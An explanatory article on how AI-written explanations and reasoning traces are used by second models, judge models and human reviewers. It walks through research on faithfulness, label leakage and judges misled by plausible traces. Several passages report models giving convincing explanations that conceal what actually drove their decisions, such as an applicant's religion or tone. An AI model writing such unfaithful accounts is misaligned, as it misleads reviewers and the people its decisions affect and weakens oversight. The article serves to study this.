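# Model-generated explanations as input to other models and as material for human review

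## What is a model-generated explanation, and who reads it?

A model-generated explanation, or rationale, is a text in which an AI model gives reasons for an answer. Most come from large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. Organisations use these models to sort documents, mark work and recommend decisions, and a model that gives an answer can nearly always give reasons as well. The explanation goes either to a second model, which uses it to reach its own judgement, or to a reviewer, a person who must accept, change or reject the first model's answer.

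Suppose a foundation uses a model to screen funding applications. A literacy charity asks for £60,000 to employ two tutors for a year at £35,000 each. The model answers "reject" and writes that the budget does not cover the plan. The salaries do exceed the request by £10,000, but the charity has attached a letter in which the town council promises another £15,000, so the rejection is probably a mistake.

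### The kinds of explanation

The remark about the budget could have come about in several ways, and the wording alone often won't reveal which.

| Kind | Who writes it, and when | What it might look like here |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace (chain of thought) | The deciding model, before its answer | "Two tutors, £70,000. They ask for £60,000. Any other income? None in the budget table. So it falls short." |
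| Summary of the trace | Usually another model, from the trace | "Compared salaries with the sum requested and found a gap." |
| Post-hoc rationale | A model that already has the answer and must justify it | "The budget does not cover the plan: salaries alone exceed the grant by £10,000." |
| Dual explanation | A model that must argue both ways | "For rejecting: salaries exceed the grant. Against: the council's letter would close the gap." |
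| Another model's rationale | A model that did not take the decision | "The application probably failed because its salaries exceed the grant." |

These kinds overlap. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) prepared most of them for problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They kept the trace that one model, DeepSeek R1, wrote while solving each problem, and had a second model condense it to under 250 words. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc rationales from the question and R1's answer, so they were also another model's rationales. The researchers instructed V3 to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

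Their worked example, a definite integral, suggests what each format loses. The trace gives the integration line by line, including a point where R1 rechecks a rule by deriving it again. The summary replaces all of this with "after performing the necessary calculations", so a reader can't use it to check the integration. R1's answer was correct, so the half of the dual explanation that argues against it consists largely of errors a solver might have made, such as a wrong sign. R1 had made none of them, and a reader still has to work out which objections describe a real fault.

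Users of the best-known commercial models do not see raw traces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, no setting returns one. Developers can get at most a summary written by a different model, and the current models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe a similar arrangement, in which the raw trace stays hidden and developers get a summary only if they turn it on. Some other companies are more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a separate field for the chain of thought alongside the answer, and Mistral returns a full block of reasoning before the answer when a developer sets the reasoning effort high. OpenAI also publishes models called gpt-oss that anyone can download and run, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers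 can pass on those models' raw traces.

All of this documentation addresses developers, who choose what their product displays. The foundation's staff would most likely see the answer followed by a sentence or two of reasons, and perhaps a summary of the trace. If the model settled on "reject" first and wrote the reasons afterwards, those sentences are a post-hoc rationale. The reasons may still be true, but the order of writing doesn't tie them to the decision. A dual explanation, or a rationale from a second model, appears only if someone asks for one.

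### What a reader may want from it

People who ask for an explanation want different things. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that report experiments on whether explanations improve people's understanding, and found that every measure in them tested understanding of one of three quantities. The first is *f*(*x*), the right answer in case *x*. Someone who wants help with the task itself is trying to learn *f*. The second is *g*(*x*), the model's answer. Someone who wants to know how the model decides, including what it would answer in other cases, is trying to learn *g*. The third is the model's error, *z*(*x*), which equals 1 when *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ and 0 when they agree. Someone who wants to check a particular answer is trying to estimate *z*.

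When there are only two possible answers and the reader can see the model's, checking the answer is equivalent to doing the task. A reviewer who knows that "reject" is wrong knows that the foundation should fund the charity. Checking and doing the task differ when there are more options. If the foundation can also award part of the sum, a reviewer may be sure that "reject" is wrong and still not know how much to grant. They also differ when the reader gets the explanation without the answer, as in some experiments with a second model.

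Chen and colleagues describe how people want different things from the same decision. A loan officer mainly wants to get the case right. A loan applicant may care more about how the model decides and where it errs, with an appeal in mind, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's decisions and errors comply with the law. At the foundation, the corresponding people are the programme officer, the charity, and whoever inspects the foundation's use of the model.

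The sentence about the budget gives the programme officer quite a good start on checking, because it names two figures that she can look up and quickly subtract. It is less helpful for the task itself because it leaves out the council's letter, and an officer who checks only the subtraction will confirm a mistaken rejection. The sentence may also not reflect how the model decides, since the model might have approved the same figures in a more formally worded application. The charity would then spend a month on a new budget and be rejected again.

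An explanation can also help people check a model's answers while containing nothing true about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a hypothetical system that "explains" its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error. Yet every highlight misreports what the system relied on. Although the example is artificial, it shows that better decisions by users are not evidence that the explanations describe the model.

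### Faithful and plausible

Researchers have names for the two properties that the invented system separates. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the model's answer. It is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is true. Neither property guarantees the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful might be the worst case. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

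Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found plausible but unfaithful text in a case close to the funding example. They took 2,500 synthetic loan applications and produced two versions of each that differed in a single attribute. They compared a model's decisions on the two versions and searched its written reasoning for mentions of that attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave each version an explanation that would satisfy a loan officer who saw it alone. It rejected one version, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

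One pair is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same text on different runs. The results across all the applications are better evidence. Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues concede that some of their rewrites may have changed more than the one attribute. The debt ratio may well have decided the outcome for most applicants. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg, who also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree because any explanation is an approximation.

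The reverse case is an explanation that is faithful but that readers would reject. In the same study, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal versions of the same applications, mostly without giving tone as a reason. If one of them had written "rejected because the letter is too chatty" about an application where tone decided the outcome, the explanation would have been faithful, but hardly any loan officer would have accepted it. Real examples are harder to find. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, perhaps comes nearest. In university admissions, its explanations openly counted an applicant's demographic background as a point in favour, while those of other models didn't mention it. But in loan cases its explanations mentioned the same sort of fact and called it irrelevant, so openly mentioning a factor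 doesn't establish how much it affected the decision.

Matton (2025) found similar problems outside loans in *Walk the Talk?*, which compared the concepts that explanations present as influential with the concepts that actually changed the answers. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and in medical questions some misstated which evidence had driven the answer.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Still, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers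 help other models predict how the explaining models will answer elsewhere.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. The foundation's model may have rejected the charity because of the £10,000 gap, having missed the letter. Its explanation would then be faithful and plausible, but its answer would be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports on the model, which seems right for a reviewer. Their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation seems too strong. The programme officer can add up two salaries and look for other income, whatever the model's actual reason was. The charity, however, needs a faithful account because it has to decide what to change.

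### Why readable text did not solve the problem

For a long time, people could not understand the explanations models produced, which highlighted pixels or assigned weights to words. Ordinary sentences seemed likely to solve this. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) hoped for rationales "easily understandable by humans". They gave a model a picture, a question and the correct answer, and had it write a justification. Crowd workers then judged whether the justification supported the answer. On the dataset that required the most common sense, the best version of the model passed in about 61% of judgements, against 87% for rationales written by people. The difficulty in 2020 was getting a model to write a sensible sentence at all. Faithfulness was not at issue, because the model was given the answer and had made no decision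 for its rationale to reflect.

Palod and colleagues describe the older aim of explanations as winning people's trust in systems that were reliable but could not communicate in human language, such as the chess programs they cite. Language models have the opposite problem, since anyone can follow their prose but their answers are not guaranteed to be correct. Their training helps explain why. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point out that these models learn from a mass of human writing and that developers later adjust them to people's ratings of their responses. Both stages push models towards text that sounds like a sensible person's reasons, without rewarding reasons that match the model's computation.

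In one example, a model judged the sentence "David Silva took a throw in", about a footballer, to be plausible and explained that throw-ins are a common part of the game. When the two answer options were swapped, the model judged the same sentence implausible, saying that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. A football fan would catch the mistake at once, but other readers would have no way to choose between the two confident explanations.

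Readers' sense that they understand how an AI reached its answer is a poor guide to whether they do. Palod and colleagues showed answers to the exam problems to high school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, and asked after every problem whether the text had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the post-hoc rationales and 56.5% of the raw traces, but their success at telling right answers from wrong ones did not follow these ratings. DeepSeek V3 wrote the rationales but had no part in solving the problems. The traces came from the model that gave the answers, though they may not have been faithful either.

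### The two routes

In the funding case, an explanation on its way to a second model passes through these steps:

1. The first model reads the application, answers "reject" and writes its explanation.
2. A program copies the explanation into the second model's input, usually with the application and sometimes with the answer.
3. The second model returns a result. It may classify the application afresh, act as a judge model and say whether "reject" is correct, or predict what the first model would answer to other applications.
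4. The program acts on that result, or forwards it to a person.

On the route to a reviewer, a person takes the second model's place:

1. The first model reads the application, answers "reject" and writes its explanation.
2. A screen shows the programme officer the answer and the explanation, with the application within reach.
3. She reads as much of the application as time allows, and accepts, changes or rejects the answer.
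4. The foundation sends the charity her decision.

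## What does a second model gain from reading an explanation?

How much a second model can gain from an explanation depends on how the explanation is used and on what the model could have worked out without it. A program can give the model the explanation with or without the original case. Developers can also include explanations in the model's training data.

### Three designs

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, label the designs using I for the input, R for the rationale and O for the output. In a pipeline (I→R and R→O), one model reads the funding application and writes a rationale, and a second model answers from the rationale alone. In the IR→O design, the second model reads both the application and the rationale. Developers can also train a model on examples that contain an input, a rationale and an answer. The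 model then handles new applications without being given a rationale.

Pipelines attracted researchers who wanted faithful explanations, because a second model that sees only the rationale can base its answer on nothing else. In older versions, the first model selected part of the input as the rationale instead of writing one, and hid the rest, which can protect the second model from distractions. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, inserted misleading sentences into texts, such as a remark about horrible tea in a favourable beer review. Under the strongest attacks, the pipelines in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, while models given the full text lost 11% to 27%. The protection was inconsistent, though, and depended on where the inserted sentence appeared and how it was worded.

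Pipelines with written rationales go back at least to *e-SNLI* (2018), which introduced a dataset of the same name. Each item pairs two sentences, and the task is to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote an explanation for each correct label. Such pipelines have difficulty because a written rationale often makes sense only next to the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", from which the reader must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. They trained reader models on rationales written by people. Adding the question to the input raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on one version of a commonsense dataset and from 68.6% to 80.8% on another. On e-SNLI the gain was only about one point, probably because the annotators were told to write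 explanations that could stand alone.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that rationales written from the input alone were worse than those written together with the answer. They used T5, a small language model by today's standards, and tested how often a reader could pick the right answer from each kind of rationale. On the first commonsense dataset, the reader was right 62.0% of the time with rationales written together with the answer and 53.5% with those written from the question alone. On e-SNLI, the figures were 90.5% and 89.1%.

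A rationale has to argue for an answer, so a model that writes one from the question alone must implicitly choose an answer first. But it was never trained to pick the right one, and has to learn this from the wording of the rationales in its training data. That is feasible in e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples and three labels. It is harder in the commonsense dataset, which has 7,610 training questions and 6,387 different answer options, so most options rarely recur.

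Some of the better model's advantage may have come from repeating its answer, since it wrote the answer before the rationale and the test rewards any rationale from which a reader can recover the right answer. Neither kind of rationale helped a reader that could see the question. That reader had learned to rely on good rationales, and these were poor. Compared with no rationale, the better ones lowered its accuracy on the first commonsense dataset by 6.2 points and the worse ones by 12.1, while rationales written by people raised it by 21.3.

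Developers now train models to reason before answering, based on whether the final answer is correct. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models this way on medical calculations and gave their reasoning traces to five other models. Training raised a Llama model's accuracy from 12% to 45%, and the average accuracy of the five models given its traces rose from 25% to 44%. A DeepSeek model improved from 11% to 18%, but the models given its traces stayed at about 30%. Training on answers can therefore make a model's reasoning more useful to other models, but it doesn't always do so.

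Results for rationales in training data are also mixed. *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning* (2025) reports that adding rationales raised accuracy at classifying emotions by 8.7 points, but performance collapsed on one emotion that had few examples and some flawed rationales. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), training on rationales and labels worked better than training on labels alone for three of four models that judged whether images were persuasive. Asking the models trained only on labels to write a rationale before answering lowered their scores by 5.5 to 9.4 points.

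The style of the rationales can greatly affect how well a student model performs. *TraceForge* (2026) compares training sets that pair the same answers, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning traces written in different styles. On two coding tests, students trained on traces in the style of their own model family scored about 59 and 60. Students trained on the other traces, which narrated solutions in a generic voice and often restated the answer instead of deriving it, scored about 4 and 7.

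### Why an ideal reader would gain nothing

A rationale can help a reader that already has the application. This may seem odd, because the first model wrote the rationale from that same application and had no obvious source of new information.

An ideal reader that has the same application, knows exactly how applications relate to right answers, and can carry out any calculation could already work out anything the rationale points out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state this formally in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* as the data processing inequality. If *X* is the input, *Y* the right answer and *t* any function, then *I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the input can't add to what it reveals about the answer. This holds even though language models choose their words partly at random,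 because random choices carry no information about the answer.

Real readers are limited. Xu and colleagues compare them to someone who has intercepted encrypted messages. The messages contain the enemy's plans, and unlimited computation would reveal them, but in practice only the decrypted text is any use. They therefore define information relative to *V*, the set of prediction rules that a given reader can apply. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the reader's remaining uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X*, when it uses the best rule in *V*. The gain from a rationale *R* is then

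*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *R*).

Suppose the foundation only wants to know whether each applicant's request covers the salaries, and half of the requests do. The second model is a small classifier that recognises words but can't do arithmetic. Even with the figures in the literacy charity's application, it can only guess, so its uncertainty is one bit, as for a coin toss. The first model then writes, "Salaries come to £70,000, which is above the request." If the first model's sums are always correct, a classifier that has learned what "above" and "below" signal will get every case right. Its uncertainty falls to zero, so the rationale was worth one bit. The same sentence was worth nothing to the ideal reader, because that reader had no uncertainty to begin with.

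If the first model gets one sum in ten wrong and the classifier can't tell which, the classifier's accuracy still rises from 50% to 90%. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the rationale provides about 0.53 bits of information.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge. The first model may have learned that councils rarely withdraw funding they have promised in writing, and a smaller model may not have. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that any quantity computed from an input creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea with a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. However, if the council's letter was in the first model's input but not the second's, the rationale adds new evidence, and even an ideal reader could gain from it.

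By this definition the gain can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues assume a reader that can ignore whatever doesn't help. Actual models may not be able to. Training can teach a model how much weight to give a rationale, but a model that is only given one in its prompt hasn't had that training.

### Trained readers and prompted readers

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of these two kinds of reader in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* They used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, with equal numbers of each label, and all 750 health claims in HealthFC. Medical experts had labelled each HealthFC claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and the dataset includes the evidence and a short explanation of each verdict.

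Dhaini and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o mini, Mixtral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3) write new explanations for every item, once with four human explanations as examples and once without. This gave eight sets of explanations per dataset. The models were told not to reveal or hint at the label. The researchers then fine-tuned four small classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT) on part of the data, with the explanations included. They also gave three larger language models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3) the item and the explanation in a prompt, without training them on the task.

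The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over each kind of reader. Each range runs from the least to the most helpful of the eight sets of explanations.

| Readers and dataset | Compared with no explanation | Compared with human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifiers, e-SNLI | +8.3 to +19.4 | −20.7 to −9.6 |
| Fine-tuned classifiers, HealthFC | +3.7 to +7.0 | +0.9 to +4.2 |
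| Prompted models, e-SNLI | −15.5 to −7.1 | −31.0 to −22.6 |
| Prompted models, HealthFC | −7.6 to +5.2 | +1.4 to +14.2 |

The fine-tuned classifiers gained on average from every set of explanations. The prompted models lost accuracy with all eight sets on e-SNLI and with six of the eight on HealthFC, where only Llama 3's explanations helped. Subtracting one column from the other shows that human explanations lowered the prompted models' accuracy on HealthFC by about 9 points, so most of the positive figures in the bottom right corner mean only that the model-written explanations lowered accuracy less. On e-SNLI, the same subtraction shows that human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 points for the fine-tuned classifiers and 15 for the prompted models.

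Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the prompted models had not learned to use explanations, and that e-SNLI's step-by-step logic conflicted with the models' own reasoning. HealthFC's explanations summarise evidence, which may be easier to use. The first suggestion fits the theory well. The second is a guess, and the input format is a simpler possible explanation. On e-SNLI, the researchers attached the explanation to the end of the second sentence, whose truth the model had to assess. A prompted model could have read the explanation as part of the claim, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would have learned the format. The format can't fully explain the result, because human explanations in the same position helped.

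There are also reasons for caution about the fine-tuned classifiers' gains. Each classifier trained on only about 670 of the 840 sentence pairs, and a model with so little training has a lot to gain from help. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained on roughly 55,000 pairs from the same source and found no significant change in accuracy from any of four ways of using explanations. On HealthFC, the spread between classifiers was larger than the average gain for four of the eight sets. Still, randomly chosen explanations did worse than the real ones, so the content of the explanations mattered.

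### Label leakage

A 29-point gain from human explanations may not show that good reasons help, because the explanations tend to give away the answers. As *NILE* (2020) describes, e-SNLI's annotators wrote their explanations for labels that were already in the dataset. In *e-SNLI*, a network that read only the explanations, without either of the two sentences, chose the correct label 96.83% of the time.

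This is label leakage, where the wording of an explanation gives away the answer and a reader can copy the answer without using the reasons. Hase and colleagues estimated how common it is by checking whether a model could recover the label from the explanation alone. It could for about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in a commonsense dataset. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. For example, "a standing person can't be sitting" implies the label "contradiction" without naming it. So an instruction not to hint at the label, like the one in the study by Dhaini and colleagues, probably reduces leakage without eliminating it.

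*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly leakage can distort a measurement. The paper compares two kinds of rationale for yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. One kind listed relevant facts (he is a person, horses are bigger than people, people can ride horses), and the other was only the sentence "The answer is True" or its opposite. By the simplest measure, the increase in a reader's accuracy, the facts scored 0.138 and the bare answer 0.406. A researcher who relied on this measure would rate the bare answer as the better explanation, even though it gives no reasons.

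Researchers have tried several corrections. Hase and colleagues sort explanations into those that leak and those that don't, calculate the gain in each group, and average the two with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 4. The unadjusted gain is 17.6 points and the adjusted gain is 8. Their reader predicts the explaining model's answer rather than the correct one, but the adjustment works the same way. The adjusted gain can't be calculated if every explanation leaks, because the second group is then empty.

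*REV* (2022) instead measures what a rationale adds beyond the input and the label, by comparing it with an empty rationale that merely turns the question and its answer into a statement. Jiang and colleagues object that the empty rationale already gives the answer away, which leaves almost nothing for the real one to add. In their own method, a small model finds the words that give away the label, a second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and the researchers train the reader on all the versions so that it learns to ignore those words. With this control, the facts score 0.115 and the bare answer 0.038. The scales differ, so only the order is comparable, but the facts now rank above the bare answer, as they should.

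Outside experiments, a leaked label may be wrong. In e-SNLI it is always correct, but the foundation's model has no answer key, so its explanation can leak only the model's own answer. A second model that copies this answer becomes as accurate as the first, which may be an improvement if the first is better. But the foundation could get the same improvement by passing on just the word "reject". Testing whether the reasons contribute anything requires comparing a reader that gets the answer and the reasons with one that gets only the answer.

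### Reasoning traces between current models

The prompted models in the study by Dhaini and colleagues date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Models trained to reason at length make much better use of other models' text. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models reasoning traces from three stronger ones. On their own, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the stronger models solved between 70% and 84%. With a complete trace, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of the stronger ones on average.

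That could be copying, because a complete trace usually contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When the reader had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first successes came only after the correct answer had appeared. When it could continue reasoning from where the trace stopped, 88% of its first successes came before the answer appeared, so those successes were not just copying. The trace had given the reader a useful approach in about half of those cases and concrete intermediate results in the other half, though a language model did most of this classification.

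The same experiment gave different results on multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. There, 64% of the reader's first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the explanation, even when the reader had to reply immediately. The reader's own knowledge evidently played a larger part on these questions.

To address leakage, Pal and colleagues had another model delete explicit statements of the answer from each trace. On 100 medical calculations, models that read the same trace agreed with each other up to 66% of the time, compared with 25% without one. Sometimes they agreed on a wrong answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 14% to 34% correct when it read traces from one with 32 billion, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 43% to 24% when it read the small model's traces.

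The bad traces influenced gpt-oss-20b, whereas an ideal reader would have ignored them. Judge models that read explanations may also be swayed by bad ones. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points mean little, but a 19-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

### What the second model already has

Two studies from 2026 illustrate that what a second model gains from an explanation depends heavily on what it can already see. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) compared two models at predicting which credit card clients would default. One was a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees. The other was Claude Sonnet 5, which read the same columns of figures about each client as text. The study scored each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen client who paid.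 Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Adding Claude's answer and stated confidence to the random forest's inputs barely changed its performance. AUC fell by 0.002 and the share of defaulters caught rose by 0.002, and neither change was significant. Claude's confidence was the forest's most important input, but Claude had derived it from columns the forest already had, so it replaced information without adding any.

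Passing information the other way did help. When Claude received the random forest's prediction and a shorter list of columns, its AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78, nearly matching the forest's own 0.79. The forest had learned from 24,000 clients with known outcomes, while Claude had seen twelve examples, so the forest's prediction could give Claude information it lacked about how repayment histories relate to defaults. The study covers one dataset and one language model, and Datta and Prahallad note that a language model with access to other material, such as free text, might have contributed more.

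Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Long Text to Predictive Features*, studied a case of that kind. Their classifier, XGBoost, also works on columns of numbers and can't read text, but much of what a lender knows about its customers is in call transcripts and written remarks. They had a language model write small programs that turn a long text into numbers, and gave those numbers to the classifier. AUC rose on all four datasets:

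| Dataset | Without the text | With numbers drawn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about borrowers by their contacts | 0.627 | 0.680 |
| Calls between borrowers and customer service | 0.532 | 0.555 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.857 | 0.888 |
| Celebrity news, true or false | 0.915 | 0.947 |

Part of the improvement comes from having access to the text. On the celebrity news, a much cruder method based on word counts already reached 0.940. On the remarks about borrowers, word counts reached only 0.632, so the programs contributed most of the improvement there.

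Neither study passed on an explanation. Datta and Prahallad passed on an answer with a confidence score, and Dai and colleagues passed on features, meaning measured properties of the text. One of the programs used by Dai and colleagues counts certain filler words in a call and divides by the length of the transcript. The result may help to predict a default, but it doesn't explain any decision. The classifier also couldn't use a written explanation unless another program first turned it into numbers.

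## Does a judging model judge better when it sees the reasoning?

Developers use judge models to grade other models during training and testing because human graders are slow and expensive. At the foundation, the judge model checking the answer "reject" could read the first model's reasoning trace as well as the application.

The reasoning trace might help, because it can contain doubts that the answer leaves out. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model asked when Toyota first came to the United States. The model answered 1958, but its trace mentioned that some sources might date the first import to 1957. The answer key has 1957, so a judge that read the trace had good reason to doubt the answer.

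A trace can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Another question asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The model placed the song on the wrong album, named the wrong woman, and described her as a fan with a connection to the band. The claims after the first mistake were consistent with each other, and weaker judges accepted the answer.

### Ten judges, with and without the trace

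Tu and colleagues measured which effect is larger. They had four models answer questions and saved their traces. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Judge models then assessed each answer twice, once with only the question and answer, and once with the trace as well. The study used 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics).

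The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without writing any reasoning first. Only "certain" counted as passing the answer, so a rejection may mean only that the judge had doubts.

On Natural Questions, the smallest Qwen3 model got 23.2% of its answers right. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted 57.8% of all its answers without the reasoning trace and 88.0% with it. Tu and colleagues measure "overconfidence" as the wrong answers the judge accepted, divided by all answers. This share rose from 38.2% without the trace to 65.8% with it, but it understates how often the judge accepted a wrong answer, because only 76.8% of the answers were wrong. The judge accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the trace and 86% with it.

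The table gives the converted figures for all ten judges of this model's answers. "Agreement" is the share of all verdicts that matched the answer key. The first figure in each cell is without the trace, and the second is with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 58 → 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 → 81 | 16 → 6 | 58 → 36 |
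| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 80 | 5 → 6 | 41 → 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 → 92 | 10 → 3 | 39 → 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 | 54 → 41 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61 → 83 | 3 → 1 | 52 → 36 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 → 57 | 25 → 15 | 79 → 53 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 74 → 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 63 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 76 → 84 |

The paper lists the same pass rates for Claude as for the Llama 8B judge, evidently by mistake. Claude's agreement and its rejections of correct answers imply that it passed 43.0% of answers without the trace and 18.8% with it. The paper's separate count of changed verdicts is consistent with these figures.

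Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong and the other seven as weak, based on their size and how well they answer such questions themselves. All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace, and their agreement with the truth fell. The strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers, though for GPT-4o the difference was tiny.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

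With the trace, Claude rejected more wrong answers but also more correct ones. Of 384 wrong answers, it accepted 110 without the trace and 29 with it. Of 116 correct answers, it rejected 11 without the trace and 51 with it. Its agreement rose because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one, so rejecting more answers improved the total. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%, more than Claude did without the trace.

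If half of the answers had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, Claude's agreement would have been about 81% without the trace and 74% with it. GPT-4o's would have fallen from 79% to 77%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's would have risen from 73% to 76%. Tu and colleagues describe strong judges as "more selective" and say these judges can sometimes use the trace as evidence. The Toyota example supports this, but most of the change on Natural Questions could simply come from judges saying "certain" less readily. Traces often contain phrases such as "maybe" and "I need to make sure", which might make a cautious judge less likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right.

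The results on HotpotQA were similar. When DeepSeek-V3.1 saw the trace, it accepted 7% of the wrong answers instead of 16%, but it rejected 68% of the correct ones instead of 38%, and its agreement fell slightly. GPT-4o also became stricter, with no gain in agreement. The published figures for Claude on this dataset contradict one another, so they don't show whether the trace helped.

The strong judges' gains also did not carry over reliably to other models' answers. On Natural Questions, Claude's agreement stayed at 77.2% for answers by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and fell from 73.0% to 70.4% for answers by the 32-billion-parameter one. Without any trace, Claude rejected 9% of the smallest model's correct answers but 64% of the middle one's. This jump is hard to explain by the answers alone, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure for Claude.

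### Traces from a stronger model

The strong judges' caution largely disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces. It got 46.4% of the Natural Questions right. Tu and colleagues tested six judges on its output, and all six accepted far more wrong answers with the trace:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted without the trace (%) | With the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 91 |
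| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 63 |

Claude's agreement with the truth fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found something similar on a larger scale. They used 15 models to solve problems and check one another's solutions, on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The checkers caught errors less often when a stronger model had written the solution. These checkers reasoned before giving a verdict, so the problem isn't limited to judges that must answer immediately.

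The results of Tu and colleagues can't be explained by the possibility that strong models make errors that are harder to spot, such as naming a nearly right year. Without a reasoning trace, the three strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers from DeepSeek than from the smallest Qwen3 model. DeepSeek's answers were, if anything, easier to reject, and the judges changed their verdicts only when they could read its reasoning.

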